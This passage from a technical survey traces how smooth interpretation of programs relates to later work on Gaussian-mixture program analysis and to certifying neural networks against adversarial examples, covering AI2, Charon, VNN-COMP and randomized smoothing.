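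Merging was the main weakness in later tests too. Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger (2023), in *Smoothing Methods for Automatic Differentiation Across Conditional Branches*, combined smooth interpretation with automatic differentiation, which computes a program's derivatives alongside its output. They tried correcting the spread after assignments and the shape after branches, but the error from merging outweighed the improvement. If one path sets a variable to 0 and another sets it to 1, merging them gives a Gaussian centred on 0.5, and the rest of the program then runs on a value that neither path could produce. In their tests, merging made the slope jump and sometimes gave it the wrong sign, which would send a search uphill.

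Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger also compared smooth interpretation with random sampling, which its inventors had dismissed. Smooth interpretation did well at setting booking limits for a hotel and training a small neural network to control an air conditioner. It was too slow to compete on a model of an epidemic, and made no substantial progress in timing the lights at 400 road junctions. Sampling methods gave good results most reliably across the problems, often with only 100 or 1,000 samples per step. These results are strong evidence against the claim that sampling would be hopelessly inaccurate, at least for estimating which way a search should move.

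### Guarantees from bounding programs

The 2010 algorithm comes with no limit on how far its answer can be from the true smoothed value. In their 2011 paper, Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama set out three properties that an approximate smoother should have, and designed one that has them:

- **Soundness:** the smoother returns an interval that always contains the exact smoothed value.
- **Robustness:** the ends of the interval vary smoothly with the input x, and their slope is no greater than a linear function of x and β.
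- **β-robustness:** the same kind of limit applies when β changes, so the landscape doesn't change wildly each time the search lowers β.

Robustness in this sense is weaker than having a Lipschitz constant, because the bound on the slope can grow with x. It also doesn't guarantee that the slope itself is Lipschitz continuous, which many optimisation methods need, although Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama state that it does. For example, the slope of sin(x²) is never more than 2|x|, but it oscillates faster and faster as x grows.

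The new design first uses abstract interpretation to find two simpler programs, one whose output is never above the original's and one whose output is never below it. Each is a sum of finitely many linear pieces, and each piece applies only while every variable stays within a fixed interval. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama can smooth such pieces exactly. For a single variable, the piece that equals αx + γ between a and b, and 0 elsewhere, becomes:

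(αx + γ) · [Φ((b−x)/β) − Φ((a−x)/β)] + αβ · [φ((a−x)/β) − φ((b−x)/β)]

Smoothing is a weighted average with positive weights, so it preserves order. If one program's output is never above another's, the same is true after smoothing. The exact smoothed value of the original program therefore lies between the two smoothed bounds. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama prove soundness for every β, and the other two properties as long as β stays above some fixed positive number.

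A sound interval can still be wide. If the bounding programs are far apart, a search that minimises one of the bounds may reveal little about the original program. The 2011 paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how tight the bounds are in practice.

### The Euler tool

Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama released a tool for programmers, Euler, that used the 2010 algorithm, without these guarantees. The paper *Euler* describes how a programmer writes the outline of a program in a C-like language, with question marks in place of the unknown numbers. The tool then searches for values that minimise the program's output, lowering β as it goes.

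The example is a controller for parallel parking. The car should reverse in a straight line, turn towards the kerb, and later turn away from it. The unknowns are the times and rates of the two turns. In 68 of 100 runs from random starting points, Euler reached the best known error, 10.6. Plain Nelder-Mead got an error between 10 and 15 in 26 runs, and its most common error was about 40, which meant the car was very badly parked.

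However, both of the times Euler found are negative (about −37 and −41), so the controller goes through the first two stages in the first time step and after that only turns away from the kerb. This minimises the error but doesn't follow the programmer's plan. Euler can't enforce limits on the unknowns, so the programmer would have to add a penalty for negative times to the error.

### Gaussian mixtures in current work

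Researchers are still developing the idea of running a program on a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted list of Gaussians. *DeGAS* (Randone, Doz and colleagues, 2026) applies it to probabilistic programs, which make random choices as they run. It builds on *Inference of Probabilistic Programs with Moment-Matching Gaussian Mixtures* (2023), which introduced a more accurate way of handling branches.

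After a branch, DeGAS approximates the values that take each path with a Gaussian that has their true mean and spread. It also tracks dependencies between variables, which the 2010 algorithm ignored. In the example "if x > 0 then skip else x := 0", the path where x > 0 gets a mean of 1.01 instead of 0.5, and the final average is the correct 0.698. Errors can still build up over several branches, because each Gaussian has the right mean and spread but the wrong shape.

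DeGAS also needs much less artificial noise. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama added noise to every input to create a slope, whereas a probabilistic program already contains randomness that can provide one. Randone and colleagues add a tiny amount only at certain steps, such as after "y := 1", where y has no spread, or after "y := x + 1", where x determines y completely. They prove that the result is then differentiable in the program's parameters, and that the effect of the added noise vanishes as the noise shrinks to zero. DeGAS can therefore calculate slopes by automatic differentiation, without sampling. The language has no loops, so a simulation needs separate code for every time step.

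Randone and colleagues compared how well DeGAS and two standard methods, variational inference and Markov chain Monte Carlo, recover a program's parameters from data. DeGAS had the lowest error, or tied for it, on 9 of the 12 benchmarks where they could measure the error. On two of those nine, though, the recovered parameters were still off by more than 60% on average. DeGAS did worst on a program with many nested branches, where its average error was 169%, compared with 14% for Markov chain Monte Carlo.

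DeGAS has its clearest advantage on programs that branch on a continuous random quantity. In one small such program, it converged when neither standard method did. It also estimated the parameters of noisy versions of the thermostat and gearbox. Given 100 simulated temperature records from a thermostat with thresholds of 17 and 20, it started from 15 and 22 and recovered 16.78 and 19.97 in about a minute. For a gearbox with true shift speeds of 10 and 20, it found 8.69 and 19.24.

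Like Euler, DeGAS can meet a badly specified goal in an unintended way. In one test, it had to choose the spring and damper under a bouncing ball so that the ball would rise back to a height of at least 7. The score for this goal increased from 0.002 to 0.979, but the damping coefficient was negative, which means the damper pushes the ball along instead of slowing it down.

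## Neural network certification and what it shares with the earlier work

An image classifier usually gives each possible label a score and outputs the highest-scoring label. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a tiny change to an image can make an accurate neural network choose the wrong label. Researchers call such altered inputs *adversarial examples*. Certifying a network means proving that none exist in some region of inputs. The usual property to prove is *local robustness*, which holds if the network gives the same label to every input within a given distance of a particular input.

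*Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of a network with one input, x, and two labels, A and B. At x = 0 the scores are 2 for A and 3 for B, so the label is B. (The paper misprints the 2 as 1.) The label stays B for every x from −1 to 1, so the network is robust on that interval. At x = 2 the scores are 8 for A and 6 for B, so the label changes to A.

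A Lipschitz constant can prove local robustness. In this example B leads by 1 at x = 0, and the lead has Lipschitz constant 3, so it cannot vanish within a distance of 1/3. The label actually stays the same until x = 4/3, because the lead only starts to shrink at x = 1. The bound is loose because the Lipschitz constant reflects the steepest slope anywhere, while local robustness depends only on what happens near one input. However, a Lipschitz constant holds for every image, while a local robustness certificate applies only to the image it was computed for.

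### A ReLU network as a program

Each layer of a typical network computes weighted sums of its inputs, adds constants, and applies the ReLU to each result. The ReLU is the program "if x > 0 then skip else x := 0", which Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama had used to illustrate smoothing. A ReLU network is therefore an ordinary program made of assignments and branches. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) likewise describes networks as linear steps guarded by conditions.

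The 2010 branch rule proves that every such network is continuous, since both branches give 0 at x = 0. The network also has a Lipschitz constant, because it has no loops and each of its finitely many paths has a constant slope, but it is hard to find a bound small enough to be useful.

The network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) outputs 0 until x = 0, rises steadily to 1 at x = 1, and stays there, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The robustness matrices give a bound of 2 because they add the absolute slopes of the two terms, even though those slopes cancel when x is above 1.

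The error grows when copies of this network run in sequence. The first copy's output is always between 0 and 1, and in that range the network returns its input unchanged, so any number of copies computes the same function as one copy and has the same constant, 1. But multiplying the matrices for k copies gives 2^k, which is 1,024 for ten copies. Checking every path separately, with the signs kept, would avoid this error, but a network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n paths.

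Albarghouthi (2021) notes in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that one can always rewrite a network so that abstract interpretation loses too much precision to prove the property. He concludes that developers should train networks to be easy to analyse.

Interval analysis has the same weakness on a single copy. Suppose x is between 1.5 and 2.5. Both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged, so y is x − (x − 1), which is always 1. Interval analysis bounds the first term between 1.5 and 2.5 and the second between 0.5 and 1.5. It does not track that both terms depend on the same x, so it only bounds y between 0 and 2.

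A *zonotope* is a set of values that keeps this record by writing each value in terms of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. Here x is 2 + 0.5e, where e is the unknown. The two terms are 2 + 0.5e and 1 + 0.5e, so their difference is exactly 1.

Zonotopes can also lose precision when the region crosses a guard's boundary. For x between 0.5 and 1.5, the second ReLU returns 0 up to x = 1 and rises after that. The pairs of values that the two ReLUs produce therefore form a bent line, which no single zonotope can match. Using one zonotope on each side of x = 1 avoids this loss and shows that y is between 0.5 and 1 on one side and exactly 1 on the other.

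### AI2

Chaudhuri, then at Rice University, worked on AI2 while at ETH Zurich. AI2 represents all allowed versions of an image as a zonotope and passes it through the network layer by layer. At each ReLU, it splits the zonotope at 0, applies the matching case of the ReLU to each part, and joins the results. Users can set it to keep several zonotopes instead of joining them into one. If every point in the final set gives the same label, the network is robust for those versions of the image.

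Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on images in which any bright pixel could become brighter, independently of the others. For one handwritten digit with 84 such pixels, this allowed more than 10^1154 images, too many to test one by one. They used ten images and six thresholds for what counted as bright, which gave 60 properties for each network.

On a digit classifier with 1,800 neurons, intervals proved 11 of the 60 properties, single zonotopes proved 43, and sets of up to 64 zonotopes proved 45. Reluplex, an exact method that Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, proved none of them when given an hour for each, although it disproved some. AI2 also worked on convolutional networks with 53,000 neurons, which Reluplex didn't support. (A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image.)

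AI2 cannot find counterexamples, so when a proof fails, the user doesn't know whether the network is unsafe or the analysis is too imprecise. The share of properties it proved for the convolutional networks also fell towards zero as the regions grew.

Later in 2018, Singh, Gehr and colleagues from the same group, without Chaudhuri, reported a faster system in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*. On a network with 88,500 hidden units, it verified 97% of cases in which every input value could change by up to 0.1, taking 133 seconds on average.

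### Searching for proofs and counterexamples together

Chaudhuri's next paper on the subject, with Anderson, Pailoor and Isil Dillig, addressed AI2's inability to find counterexamples. Their tool, Charon, first uses gradient descent to look for an input in the region for which the network scores another label at least as high as the correct one. If it finds one, the property is false. Otherwise, Charon tries to prove the property by abstract interpretation. If that fails, it splits the region in two and repeats the process on each half.

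On smaller regions, the search is less likely to miss a counterexample and the abstraction is more precise. A learned policy chooses which abstraction to use and where to split a region. Anderson and colleagues trained it on only 12 properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance network, then used it on image classifiers.

On 602 problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, Charon solved 59.7% more than AI2 with 64 zonotopes and 84.7% more than AI2 with one zonotope. The team rebuilt AI2 for this comparison because they didn't have the original. On the 585 problems that Reluplex could also handle, Charon solved 16.6 times as many as Reluplex. Charon found counterexamples for 123 of these problems and Reluplex for one.

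The proof that Charon always finishes assumes a Lipschitz condition, under which the output set computed by the abstraction is at most a constant times as wide as the input region. Repeated cutting shrinks the region, so the output set eventually becomes too narrow to contain two labels unless the lead is almost zero. To guarantee that it stops, Charon must report a counterexample whenever the lead falls below a small threshold δ, so some of its counterexamples may be inputs that the network still labels correctly, but by a lead smaller than δ.

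### What verifiers can certify now

Researchers compare neural network verifiers in an annual competition. Eight teams took part in 2025, with 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Eleven teams entered in July 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

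The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, bounds each neuron's output with linear functions, tightens those bounds by gradient ascent and, if they are still too loose, splits the problem into cases. It can analyse convolutional networks, recurrent networks and Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

The 2026 benchmarks included collision-avoidance networks, a vision Transformer, and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. The competition covers local robustness and other safety constraints on a network's outputs. Tools can't necessarily prove every property of a large network included in a benchmark, since difficulty also depends on the size of the input region and tools can run out of time. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

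Rounding remains a difficulty, as it was for the proofs about programs. Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but the networks run in finite precision. In 2026 the competition organisers changed the rules for borderline cases. If a counterexample breaks the property only when they allow an output error of up to 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets full points, but the result doesn't count against another tool's proof.

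### Smoothing a verifier

Chaudhuri's work on smoothing continued separately in *Bridging Boolean and Quantitative Synthesis Using Smoothed Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, Clochard and Solar-Lezama, 2014), which looked for program parameters that perform well and provably satisfy a safety condition. A search could try to minimise a verifier's bound on the chance of failure, but that bound can jump when a parameter changes slightly.

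In their example, the program branches on "x > c", and the verifier stores the distribution of x as a histogram. One bar covers values from 0.5 to 1.5 and has probability 0.21, and another covers higher values and has probability 0.02. If c is 0.5, the verifier can guarantee that x exceeds c with probability at least 0.23. If c is slightly larger, the guarantee drops to 0.02, because the histogram doesn't show where the values lie within the first bar.

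Chaudhuri and colleagues replaced the verifier's operations with continuous approximations. These are unsound, but they approach the sound verifier as the smoothing parameter β shrinks to zero. The search lowers β in steps, as in the 2010 work. In tests on a thermostat and an aircraft controller, smoothing improved the parameters found, and pursuing safety and performance together worked better than pursuing one after the other.

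In *Safe Neurosymbolic Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Execution*, Yang and Chaudhuri (2022) applied a similar idea to programs that contain neural networks. In their example, x is between −5 and 5 and the network computes y from x. The program sets z to x + 10 if y ≤ 1 and to x − 5 otherwise, and it is safe if z does not exceed 1. The first path is always unsafe and the second is always safe, so training must push y above 1 for every x.

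Adjusting the network cannot make z safer on the first path, because z doesn't depend on the network's output, y, there. Yang and Chaudhuri's method, DSE, therefore also gives each path a probability. If y can be anywhere from −2 to 2, three quarters of that interval satisfies y ≤ 1, so the unsafe path has probability 0.75. Training can then lower this probability by gradient descent. The 2010 algorithm divided weight between paths in much the same way, using a Gaussian instead of an interval.

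Yang and Chaudhuri compared DSE with an extended version of DiffAI, a leading method for training networks to be verifiable. On four of five small test programs, each tested with three network sizes, DSE produced programs with 70% to 100% of their abstract paths provably safe. DiffAI scored zero in 11 of those 12 cases. Both methods scored 100% on the fifth program.

On four larger control and navigation tasks, DSE reached a safety score of about 80% with only 200 training examples. A safety proof for the whole program requires 100%. Because DSE samples paths during training and can miss a rare unsafe one, Yang and Chaudhuri used a separate sound analysis to calculate these scores.

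DSE has a trade-off like the one for β. Dividing the inputs into smaller pieces makes the analysis more precise, but if each piece follows only one path, the path probabilities provide no gradient for training.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used the same Gaussian average as smooth interpretation to make classifiers robust. Their method adds random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, runs the classifier on each, and outputs the most common label. If that label has probability p under the noise, and p is above ½, the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every input within the radius:

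R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ, and distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the input values. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The worst case is a classifier whose two labels meet at a flat boundary, since no other shape of boundary gives a smaller radius for the same probability. Moving straight across that boundary is like running the program "if x > a then 1 else 0", whose smoothed value is Φ((x − a)/σ). A probability of 0.9 means the input is 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary, and moving it there lowers the probability to ½. The slope bound for smoothed programs also gives a valid radius here, but only 0.50 standard deviations.

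Cohen and colleagues built a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, that was both correct and certified within a radius of 0.5 on 49% of images. No other kind of certified defence had worked on ImageNet at that time. But a change of 0.5, spread evenly over a whole picture at the usual resolution of 224 × 224, shifts each colour value by only about a third of one of its 255 steps.

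Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama rejected sampling in 2010 because it might miss executions that mattered. In a classifier, each sample counts as 1 if it votes for a given label and 0 if it doesn't, so a behaviour with a one-in-a-thousand chance can change the average by at most 0.001. In a program with unbounded output, a path with a one-in-a-million chance could return a billion and raise the average by 1,000. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that most work on randomized smoothing assumes outputs between 0 and 1.

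Because the votes are bounded, the number of samples needed doesn't depend on the size of the network. If 90% of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, puts that label's true probability above 89.4% with 99.9% confidence. The certificate is therefore probabilistic, as *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out, whereas a proof by AI2 has no such chance of error.

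Sampling can fail to guide a search even when outputs are bounded. The wheel controller's error was always either 0 or 10, but if only 4 runs in 100,000 hit the target, a sample of 1,000 will usually contain none, leaving the search on a plateau. Certification is easier because it only has to confirm that one probability is large.

Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama used the smoothed function to find parameters and then ran the original program. Cohen and colleagues' guarantee, by contrast, applies only to the smoothed classifier, so users have to run the network on many noisy copies of the input for every prediction.

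### Evidence of influence

The later papers contain little evidence that the work on continuity led to neural network certification. Gehr and colleagues cite the 2010 and 2011 papers on continuity and robustness, but only as related work. They describe the programs in that literature as small but complex, with loops and arrays, and neural networks as simpler in structure but potentially massive. They call Majumdar and Saha's earlier definition similar to their own. They don't cite smooth interpretation, and neither Anderson and colleagues nor Yang and Chaudhuri cite any of the 2010–2012 papers.

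Neural network verification also had other origins. Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella used abstraction to verify a network in 2010, the year of the first continuity paper, although their network had only six neurons. Reluplex extended the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. AI2 relies mainly on abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, and on a zonotope method that other researchers published in 2009.

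When AI2 has too many zonotopes, it joins the two whose centres are closest, much as the 2010 smoothing algorithm merges similar Gaussians. Gehr and colleagues credit the idea of keeping a limited number of sets to two other papers, from 2006 and 2007, so a common source is a simpler explanation for the similarity than unacknowledged borrowing.

Charon is closer to a toolkit that Chaudhuri and colleagues imagined in 2012, which would combine numerical optimisation with logical methods for analysing code. Charon does this for neural networks, although Anderson and colleagues don't mention the earlier proposal.

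In their 2010 paper on smoothing, Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama treated neural networks as a precedent, describing smooth approximation as already well known in that field. The perceptron, an early artificial neuron, outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. This step gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so later networks used an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid instead. Gaussian smoothing turns a program's guard into the same kind of curve, and Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama applied smooth approximation to controllers.

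The 2014 paper on smoothing a verifier is the clearest link between the early and later work. Yang and Chaudhuri call its method "closely related to DSE and DIFFAI", but say it would be impractical to scale to programs with neural networks because it doesn't use modern gradient-based learning.
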